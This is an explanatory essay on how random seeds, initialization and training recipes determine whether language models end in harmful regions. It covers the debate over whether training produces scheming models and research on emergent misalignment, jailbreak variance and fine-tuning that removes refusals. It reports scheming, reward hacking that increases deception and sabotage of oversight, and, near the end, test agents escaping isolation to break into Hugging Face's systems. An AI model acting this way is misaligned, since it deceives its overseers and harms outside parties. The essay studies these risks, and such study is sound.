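Results from repeated runs do not always cluster around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a correct rule based on grammatical structure and a wrong one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100 percent if it follows the correct rule and zero if it follows the wrong one.

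Each setting had 80 seeds. With six layers, most models scored 100 percent and some scored zero. With three layers, the scores formed a single group around 70 percent, apparently because these models were too small to learn either rule consistently.

Pretraining a large model 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, in a version with 0.5 billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the data, the models fell into two groups. One group stayed near zero because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With a 1.5-billion-weight version, all 80 models scored at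 least 25 percent.

The training losses of the 80 seeds formed a single smooth hump, with no sign of the two groups. A few repeats can also miss one of the groups. If one run in ten ends in the smaller group, a set of five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time.

### When runs part ways

To find out when two runs become committed to different outcomes, researchers need a way to tell whether they have ended in the same basin. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) uses a straight line between the two trained networks. For networks $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the barrier in the loss $L$ is

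$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\right]$$

If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

A loss barrier between two networks does not prove that they behave differently. In the two-weight network, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ compute the same function, and both have a loss of 0.04. The straight line between them passes through $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 1.04, so the barrier is 1. The straight line between $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ has a barrier of about 0.32, although the curved valley floor connects them with no rise in loss.

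In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used barriers to measure how sensitive training is at each stage. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. With a small image network, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier at the end. Small changes had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through training, only a change about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced a barrier.

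Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks did not lower the barriers. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar internal activity. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned different functions, though they cannot rule out that a better matching exists.

Runs from a shared pretrained model usually differ less, partly because they start after the early period when training is most sensitive, and much of the outcome is already set. In the image experiments, pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, and longer pretraining generally made them more stable.

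Language models are less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had completed 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were highest for the version with the most pretraining. McCoy's 100 networks also behaved differently from one another despite a shared start. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding that these networks lie in two separate basins, one for networks that use sentence structure and one for those that rely on shared words.

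### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose that each run has the same probability $p$ of ending in a harmful region, and that $n$ independent runs all turn out safe. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$.

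| Runs, all safe | Upper bound on the probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Fifty safe runs cannot exclude a probability of 5 percent, though the true probability may be far below the bound, or zero. If the networks that solved the lookup tables had been the harmful ones, 50 runs would have included none of them 69 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one would require about 400 runs.

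The bound also assumes that the test detects every harmful network. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to about $6/n$.

Runs that share a pretrained model are not independent in any property that pretraining determines. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. If all 100 models had been free of a fault that arises in pretraining, the sample size for that fault would still be five, and the upper bound on how often pretraining produces it would be 45 percent.

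### Models trained only once

Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their time, only once or a few times at full scale because each run is so expensive. Even for fine-tuning, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models, and it uses three seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten pretraining runs of a model with 7 billion weights. If none of the ten had some fault, the chance of a run producing that fault could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

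A developer can test the finished network directly, and the results matter more to its users than how often the recipe fails. But a safe result is only weak evidence of what the same recipe would produce with another seed.

Repeating the recipe with smaller models can reveal which behaviours depend on the seed, and some patterns hold across sizes. In PolyPythias, measures of how the models represent grammar and meaning developed in very similar ways at all five sizes. It is harder to predict from smaller models how often an unusual outcome will occur in larger ones. The 40 smaller PolyPythias runs contained no outliers, while two of the ten largest were outliers. In the question-forming task, only the larger models split into two groups, but with Qwen2.5 the split occurred only in the smaller model. A small model may also be unable to show the behaviour at all, in which case safe results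 from it are uninformative, however many times the run is repeated.

At full scale, restarting training from a late checkpoint with different seeds takes less compute than repeating the whole run, but it measures only the variation that arises after the checkpoint. If the sensitive period comes as early as it did in the image experiments, the restarted runs will all share whatever was fixed in the first few steps of the original run.

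## The argument that harmful configurations outnumber safe ones

Developers train frontier models too few times to measure how often a training recipe produces a harmful one. Some researchers have instead tried to judge the risk by asking how many of the networks that would do well in training are harmful. The best-known argument of this kind is about scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. A scheming network would have a low training loss but act dangerously once it detected a real opportunity, so its weights would lie in a harmful region of parameter space.

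### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers AI models that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals. To scheme, such a model must understand that it is in training and know what training rewards. It must also have a goal that extends beyond the episode, which is the period over which training rewards its actions, and it must aim for high reward in order to help itself, or other AI systems, gain power later.

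Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would score well. One has exactly that goal. Another has a goal that leads to the same behavior in training, such as collecting gold objects when all the gold objects in training are coins. A third has the reward itself as its goal. The fourth is a schemer, whose goal could be almost anything long-term, even maximizing the amount of hydrogen in the universe. A schemer would aim for a high score because that might stop training from changing its goal, which it could then pursue later.

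The first three kinds need fairly specific goals, while a huge variety of goals would lead to scheming. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that score well, so, according to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer. Models that don't scheme can still cause harm, but for simplicity, "safe" here means only that a network does not scheme.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it, because it assumes every high-scoring model is equally likely, although training may favour some kinds over others. He compares it to guessing where a man went to eat. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, treating all restaurants as equally likely gives odds of ten to one for Chinese food. But the man may prefer Mexican food, so someone who doesn't know his tastes might put the odds closer to even.

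Carlsmith gives more weight to a weaker version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, scheming deserves a substantial probability. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters, because it makes scheming less of a special case. Carlsmith would give little weight to the possibility that a model aims for high scores because it wants its developers to get pay raises, since that requires one very particular goal.

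Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and suspects that it may persuade him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. After weighing all the arguments in his report, he put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent. That estimate applies to a goal-directed model, slightly more capable than humans, that understands its situation and has learned long real-world tasks by the standard methods of the time.

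### Three premises

Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of two regions also applies to the regions of harmful and safe networks with low training loss. The odds that a training run produces a harmful network depend on the volume of each region and on how strongly training concentrates runs there.

The strict argument needs three premises. First, there must be a suitable way to count networks, which here is the initialization distribution $\mu_0$. Second, harmful networks must greatly outnumber safe ones by that count. Third, training must produce networks roughly in proportion to their volume under $\mu_0$, or at least not favour safe networks strongly enough to cancel their smaller volume.

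Carlsmith counts goals. He notes in passing that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so a proper version of the argument would need a measure on that space.

### The parallel with memorization

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about generalization. There are far more ways for a network to memorize its training data than to generalize from it, because a network that only memorizes can do almost anything on new inputs, while one that generalizes has to give the right answers. If the reasoning were sound, training would nearly always produce networks that fail on new data, but in practice it usually produces networks that generalize.

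They illustrate the point with an earlier experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The network trained on 992 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions answer all of those correctly, and the exponent is almost the same as it was without that requirement. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute. The share is about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ by the binomial formula, yet the trained network did generalize.

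Belrose and Pope show that neural networks can represent the bad functions. They cite the poisoned networks that Huang and colleagues trained to fit the training data but fail on new data.

They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides the outcomes. If every orientation of a die were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. If the only outcomes are that an event happens or doesn't, every event has a probability of 50 percent.

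Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. Counting them would make more sense if a network stored its goal in one place and used the rest of its machinery to pursue whatever was stored there. But training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They therefore expect networks to learn a collection of habits for different situations, which people may or may not find useful to describe as a goal. If so, a long list of possible goals is weak evidence about how many networks of each kind there are. One commenter on the essay objected that evolution also shaped whole organisms, yet organisms still ended up with clearly separate parts.

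In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith accepts that counting would have led people to wrongly expect memorization, but he denies that this error settles the question of scheming. If Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob goes golfing, then counting venues mispredicts his choice, but this reveals little about where he eats. The success of neural networks on new data would count against scheming only if it came from a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers might also be simple.

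### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments of his own, objected in the comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Many programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them because a short program leaves more room for extra code that does nothing. If some data points lie on a straight line, for example, there is only one line through them and there are countless ways to memorize them. But countless programs compute that line, and they can outnumber the programs that memorize the points.

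Hubinger then applied this to scheming. Imagine choosing a program's goal by tossing a coin for each bit. Suppose that it takes $a$ bits to specify the simplest safe goal and $l$ bits to specify that the goal is long-term, after which any further bits merely determine which long-term goal it is. The two kinds of goal then come up with probabilities

$$2^{-a} \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{-l}$$

If $a$ is 15 and $l$ is 10, long-term goals are together 32 times as likely as the safe one, even if each particular long-term goal needs 20 more bits and is therefore much less likely than the safe one. Hubinger sees the fact that networks learn simple patterns as a reason to expect deception, since scheming might be a simple strategy that explains a lot of training data.

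A commenter pointed out that the argument assumes only one safe goal would do well enough in training. In the example, 32 safe goals of the same length would cancel the advantage. Hubinger agreed that his model left out such complications and defended it as a way to avoid errors in reasoning.

Belrose and Pope answered that they saw no reason why results about programs of varying length should apply to neural networks. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over a network's actual parameter settings, but he did not think researchers understood parameter space well enough to do it. Belrose and Pope thought the correct version of the argument would use the distribution of initial weights as its measure. They would not call that a counting argument, because it doesn't rely on the principle of indifference, though they conceded that this might be a matter of terminology.

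The initialization distribution provides the measure that the first premise needs, but it also weakens the parallel with memorization. Functions that generalize are a tiny share of all functions, but they can fill much of the parameter volume that fits the training data, because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The addition example therefore refutes an argument based on counting functions, but one based on comparing volumes may still hold.

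### Which set fills more volume

For the second premise, the number of goals that lead to scheming matters less than the volume of parameter space occupied by networks that pursue them. Carlsmith raises a similar question when he asks whether schemers could have an advantage because their goals are simpler. Any capable model must represent concepts such as honesty and reward, whether or not it schemes, but some concepts may take more to turn into a goal than others. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label any one of them. With one weight per bit, choosing the simplest concept instead of an average one would save at most 50 weights, or one part in 20 billion of a model with a trillion weights.

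Carlsmith concludes that the simplicity advantage is probably tiny. That is reasonable if simplicity matters because it frees weights for other uses. But if it matters because simpler configurations occupy more volume in parameter space, a 50-bit advantage could increase that volume by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

Even a factor that large need not determine which set fills more volume. Scheming involves extra reasoning, for example about whether it is safe to act yet, and Carlsmith notes that this could require additional weights. Suppose this reasoning fixes 100 weights that a safe network could leave free, and that each must stay within a tenth of its usual range. Each scheming goal then has $10^{-100}$ times the volume of a safe one. With $10^{15}$ scheming goals and one safe goal, the schemers would fill $10^{-85}$ times as much volume as the safe networks. If the safe goal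 instead required 100 more fixed weights than each scheming goal, the same $10^{15}$ scheming goals would fill $10^{115}$ times as much volume as the safe one.

Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming. Deep networks behave in some ways like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could succeed. Carlsmith questions a related idea, that training favours networks which behave similarly on training data and new data. A schemer pursues the same goal on both, so it is unclear whether it would count as behaving differently.

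Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their case against the counting argument cannot justify so low an estimate, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad does not show that scheming is rare. The estimate must depend on evidence of biases against scheming, which they gave only briefly.

Testing the second premise requires measuring what share of the low-loss volume is harmful. A Wang–Landau count of small classifiers with backdoors would not carry over directly to scheming, because a small classifier cannot plan. Guess and Check, which draws networks at random, is infeasible for a large language model. Researchers would also need a test that detects schemers even though schemers would try to appear safe. Measuring the local volumes of a few harmful and safe networks avoids random drawing but does not show how many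 such neighbourhoods there are. If harmful neighbourhoods were each a tenth the size of safe ones but a thousand times as numerous, they would fill 100 times as much volume in total.

Of the measurements described earlier, EleutherAI's comparison of deliberately aligned and misaligned models comes closest to testing the second premise. But EleutherAI did not estimate the total volume of parameter space that either kind occupies, so the comparison does not directly support the premise or its opposite.

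### When training does not follow the count

Experiments comparing trained and random networks give mixed evidence on the third premise. The two agree closely on the common outcomes for some networks but clearly differ for others. If the premise fails, the volume of the harmful set can overestimate or underestimate the chance that training reaches it.

Carlsmith explains how training could produce a safe model even if scheming goals vastly outnumber safe ones. He supposes there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every safe one, so a uniform draw would almost never produce a safe model. If each step of gradient descent can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. He compares the counting argument to a claim that nobody could build a working car because almost every arrangement of car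 parts doesn't work.

This depends on schemers earning less reward than safe models at some stage of training, because otherwise the reward would create no pressure against them, however many steps there were. Carlsmith expects scheming to hurt performance, because a model that works out why it should seek reward, watches for a chance to act and covers its tracks has less capacity left for its task. The size of this effect is unclear, and it may be greatest early in training, when the model has little capacity to spare.

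A small harmful volume is not reassuring either, because many training runs can still follow the slope of the loss into it, as in the 100-weight bowl. Even if training sampled low-loss networks in proportion to volume, the argument would still need a measurement of how much of that volume is harmful.

### Arguments from the path of training

Carlsmith also replied that Belrose and Pope had left out two arguments for scheming that rely on path dependence. In *Scheming AIs*, the relevant kind of path dependence is whether the result is affected by SGD having to build a network step by step. If training worked as Mingard and colleagues describe, like repeated random drawing until a network fits, the intermediate steps would make no difference. Evolution may be a contrasting case, because it has to reach each organism through small changes, which may be one reason animals don't have wheels.

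Differences between seeds do not establish that training is path-dependent. The 100 BERT networks trained by McCoy and colleagues behaved very differently from one another, but 100 independent random draws might too. Cases where the order of training tasks affects the final network would be better evidence. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter and thinks that path dependence makes scheming more likely.

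In the first of his path arguments, a model picks up a long-term goal because pursuing it happens to earn reward. A model trained to collect gold coins might develop the goal of getting gold in general, at any time. Once the model understands that it is in training, it realizes that a high score will protect this goal and begins to scheme. Developers could try to prevent this by penalizing long-term goals before the model has that understanding, while it would still pursue them openly. But they may not think of every such goal or know when the model gains that understanding. A language model may also be close to that understanding after pretraining, because it has been trained on so much text about the world.

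The second argument begins with a model that already understands its situation but has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. Training changes the goal to raise the reward, and the easiest change may be one that produces a schemer. If the model's goal is to get gold coins within the episode, removing the time limit might be enough to make it a schemer.

SGD can't jump from one goal to another. It follows the gradient, so each tiny change has to raise the reward, and a model that is slightly closer to scheming may not earn any more reward. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection. He doesn't think it decisive, because a space with so many dimensions may contain a gradual route that is hard to imagine.

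This second argument also relies on counting, but only of what lies near the current network. Carlsmith imagines ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of Bob's house. If their distances are independent and identically distributed, the nearest one is Chinese with a probability of about 91 percent. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, their number hardly affects which kind is nearest. Goals that lead to scheming may be grouped like this, because a model whose goals concern only the current episode would need a longer time horizon to reach any of them. Safe goals may also be closer, since earlier training has already pushed the model towards what it rewards. Their closeness would matter even more if the model's goal were not stored in one place, because training would then have to redirect many separate habits.

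Neither path argument depends on the volume of the whole harmful region. Carlsmith's best guess is that a direct comparison of finished networks favours non-schemers, because scheming takes extra reasoning. He thinks schemers would most likely arise if a network developed a suitable goal early in training and training then settled at a local maximum of the reward. A run could then end in a harmful region even if that region were much smaller than the safe one.

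## Whether harmful regions are met in practice

Neither counting goals nor reasoning about the path of training shows how often real runs end in harmful regions. When a network is harmful, the run may have reached that region by chance or because the data and reward led it there.

Researchers can train a network repeatedly to test whether harmful networks arise by chance or because training selects them for fitting the data or earning the reward. If chance is responsible, a few runs that differ only in their random seed will produce harmful networks and the rest won't. If selection is responsible, changing the data or the reward while keeping the seed fixed should change the outcome, and in much the same way for most seeds.

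With enough runs, this becomes a split of variance. If $h$ is the share of a network's answers that are harmful and $d$ is the recipe, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathrm{Var}_d\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid d]\big) + \mathbb{E}_d\big[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid d)\big]$$

The first term comes from differences between recipes and the second from differences between seeds. If two seeds of one recipe give 8 and 12 percent harmful answers, and two seeds of another give 38 and 42 percent, the terms are 225 and 4, so the recipe accounts for 98 percent of the variance.

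### One recipe, several seeds

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 language models with a billion weights each. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.) They used 25 collections of pretraining text, three pretraining runs with different seeds for each collection, and two safety-training seeds for each run. The text accounted for 49 percent of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the safety-training seed for 19 percent.

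About half of the variance was therefore due to chance, though the estimates are rough. The recipes were also fairly similar, since every model had the same safety training, and more varied recipes would have increased the share due to data. The variance mostly reflects ordinary scatter around an average, so it is weak evidence about whether one run in a thousand ends somewhere much worse.

The choice of training method can affect a model's safety far more than the random seed does. *DACE* (2026) compares two ways of making a language model safer by training it against an automated attacker. With three seeds per method on one 7-billion-weight model, the main differences in safety between the methods were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds.

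Fine-tuning can leave one behaviour heavily dependent on the random seed and another almost independent of it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights and found that changing the seed affected accuracy more than any of the paper's changes to the data or the recipe. Across three seeds, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Yet with all three seeds, the model reasoned in Greek every time, as intended.

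Whether a model learns to cooperate can also depend on the random seed. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to play games by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In one game, two of the eight runs, each with a different seed, earned only as much reward as a player who never cooperates, while the others earned more. With so few runs, the true probability of this outcome could be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. The researchers traced the poor runs to a numerical fault that did not develop in every run. The probabilities used in the training calculation stopped matching the ones the model had used to generate its answers, so the gradients became unreliable and the model's language deteriorated.

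### Random changes to trained weights

Another way to look for harmful regions is to start from a safe model and change its weights at random. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four openly available language models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They picked a random direction $\hat d$, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and measured safety along the line

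$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d)$$

where $\theta$ is the trained model and $S$ is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its size.

Near the trained model, $f$ stayed almost constant. Further out, it jumped and the models stopped refusing, though they could still write fluently. Peng and colleagues called the safe area a "safety basin". This is a region of nearly constant safety, whereas the basins discussed so far are defined by where gradient descent leads. Scores on ordinary knowledge questions, by contrast, peaked at the trained weights and declined gradually with distance.

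Small random changes to the weights almost never made the model harmful, but fine-tuning on harmful examples easily did. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of LLaMA 2 complied with 0.2 percent of 520 harmful requests. It complied with 85.2 percent after training on ten harmful examples and 95.4 percent after training on 100. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the rate stayed at 0.2 percent. They plotted the weights during training and found that the harmful examples alone moved the model out of the safety basin, the region around its original weights where it stays safe, while the mixture kept it inside.

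Random and directed changes differ largely because of the number of dimensions. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/\pi n}$, which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. A random change therefore moves the model along any particular harmful direction by only about one hundred-thousandth of the change's length, whereas a gradient computed on harmful examples points along such a direction from the first step.

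*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) makes it possible to put numbers on the contrast. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 out of 1 when every weight received Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.003. Over 7 billion weights, that noise moves the model a distance of about 250. The paper also derives a lower limit on safety after fine-tuning, based on how far the weights have moved. A standard result on shifted normal distributions gives a limit of this kind. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance $r$ in the worst possible direction, the average score under the same noise is still at least

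$$\Phi\left(1.28 - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $r = 0.003$ this guarantees a score of 0.61, but at $r = 0.01$ only 0.02. Real fine-tuning need not take the worst direction, so a model may stay safe much further out. But tolerating random noise of length 250 guarantees almost nothing about a directed change of length 0.01.

Small random changes can also be harmful. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reviews evidence that noise in the weights, hardware faults and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) can weaken safety behaviour.

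Random changes can also produce useful models. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this in *Neural Thickets* with models from the same Qwen2.5 family. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight, 500 times per model, and counted how often the changed model did at least as well as the original. On school mathematics problems, this share rose from 0 percent for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64 percent for the one with 32 billion. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose from 8 to 60 percent.

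A random change that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola therefore sampled up to 5,000 changes, kept the 50 that scored best on a small training set, and combined the resulting networks' answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation. In one test, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came merely from putting answers in the expected format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

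The method failed almost completely on networks without pretraining. A region can therefore make up a negligible share of the initialization distribution but more than half of the neighbourhood of a pretrained model. The contents of that neighbourhood also seem to depend on the pretraining data. When Gan and Isola trained a small network on many kinds of curves, random changes to its parameters produced a variety of predictions, but after training on straight lines alone, the predictions hardly varied.

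Gan and Isola measured accuracy on particular tasks and did not look for harmful specialists. If one random change in 1,000 gave a harmful network, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five. If harmfulness had no effect on the score, each would have a 1 percent chance of being among the best 50, so the chance of selecting at least one would be about 5 percent. If the harmful networks scored higher because they cheated, all five could be selected, and the risk would be about twenty times higher with the same random search.

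### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This is more surprising than a model learning the harmful behaviour it is trained on. Because the fine-tuned GPT-4o also does what the fine-tuning data require, its weights lie in a harmful region.

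Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and added controls that help test whether it arises by chance or by selection. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three seeds and tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

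Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. If the content of the answers made no difference, all three bad-advice runs in a field would turn out worse than all three good-advice runs one time in 20, and this would happen in all eight fields about one time in 26 billion.

The good-advice runs are weaker evidence about rare outcomes. Even with all 24 pooled, finding no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 12 percent. That figure covers only the variation from fine-tuning, because the runs share a pretrained model.

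*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the answers, respectively, were misaligned.

Rates like these depend heavily on how they are measured. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the rates vary with the questions, the model that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. A loss of ability can also be scored as misalignment. Across eight models and 13 sets of training data, the team found models with similar overall rates that misbehaved in very different ways.

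Fine-tuning on good data can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. One possible reason is that any narrow fine-tuning partly overwrites earlier safety training. That can't explain all of the effect, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice caused strong misalignment even in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

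*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it brittle. Differences in answer length explained much of its initial finding that a few good examples were enough to undo the misalignment. With lengths equalized, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Seemingly minor properties of the data can therefore determine which behaviour training produces, so outcomes are hard to predict even where chance plays little part.

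### Why the broad change is the easier one

Training a model on bad financial advice tends to change it more broadly, although it could fit the data by becoming worse at financial advice alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and co-workers found that the broader solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, and so easier to reach.

A small example shows how gradient descent can prefer one of two equally good fits. Let $a$ be how far fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that worsens advice on every subject, and $c$ how far it moves them in a direction that worsens financial advice alone. Suppose that pretraining has left the first direction five times as effective, so the loss on the financial data is

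$$L(a, c) = (1 - a - 0.2c)^2$$

Every point on the line $a + 0.2c = 1$ fits the data perfectly, including the purely narrow solution $(0, 5)$. The gradient always points along $(1,\ 0.2)$, so a run from $(0, 0)$ ends at about $(0.96,\ 0.19)$, where the broad change $a$ supplies 96 percent of the required total. Gradient descent from this start ends at the same point every time, whatever the order of the batches, whereas solutions drawn at random from a wide distribution would lie all along the line, including far from the broad solution.

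Real models have many more directions, so different runs could still find different solutions. Zhang and colleagues looked for some by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and also behaved clearly better on other questions. The differences they found were small and shrank with more test questions, as expected from noise. They note that the runs may have ended in the same minimum or in different minima with the same problem.

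Independent runs also seem to change in similar ways internally. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier evidence that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same direction in their activations. This would be unlikely if each run had reached a different part of a vast harmful region, because two random directions in 5,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.01.

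The shared direction may come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues broke models' activity into recognizable features and found one, which they called the "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. When they searched a million web pages for text related to the features responsible, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

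In a synthetic experiment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining data showed the unwanted behaviour. For an easy task, this barely affected how widely the behaviour spread after narrow fine-tuning. For a hard task, more exposure raised the ratio of the behaviour's spread to its strength on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37. So pretraining data can make a harmful region easier to reach, even when pretraining does not itself put the model there.

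Further training can move a model out of a harmful region just as easily. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. But other harmful behaviour, which researchers had deliberately implanted, has survived further training. *Aligned but Fragile* lists such persistent backdoors among the known ways to compromise a model.

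### When reward strengthens a rare behaviour

Supervised training gives the model examples of the behaviour to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, so training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. The result depends on both what the model happens to try and how it is scored.

Suppose that a model cheats in one attempt out of a million and makes 1,000 attempts per training step. The first cheat would occur after about 1,000 steps on average. If the reward then doubled the odds of cheating at every step, the model would be cheating about half the time 20 steps later. A different seed might change when the first cheat happened, but most long runs would include one. The rare event would be an action by an ordinary network, and gradient updates would then make cheating more common, without the weights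 having to wander at random through parameter space.

Wang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. One automated grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers led to broad misalignment in many of the fields, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. Because a reward carries far less information than a full example answer, Wang and colleagues take the broad misalignment to suggest that the model already had a suitable representation for training to draw on.

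Their grader explicitly rewarded bad answers. In ordinary development, a more likely problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Reward hacking can therefore lead to other harmful behaviour without the wide range of malicious answers that bad advice produced.

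### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps, were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. A research model that OpenAI had not planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

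OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It does not list chance variation between training runs.

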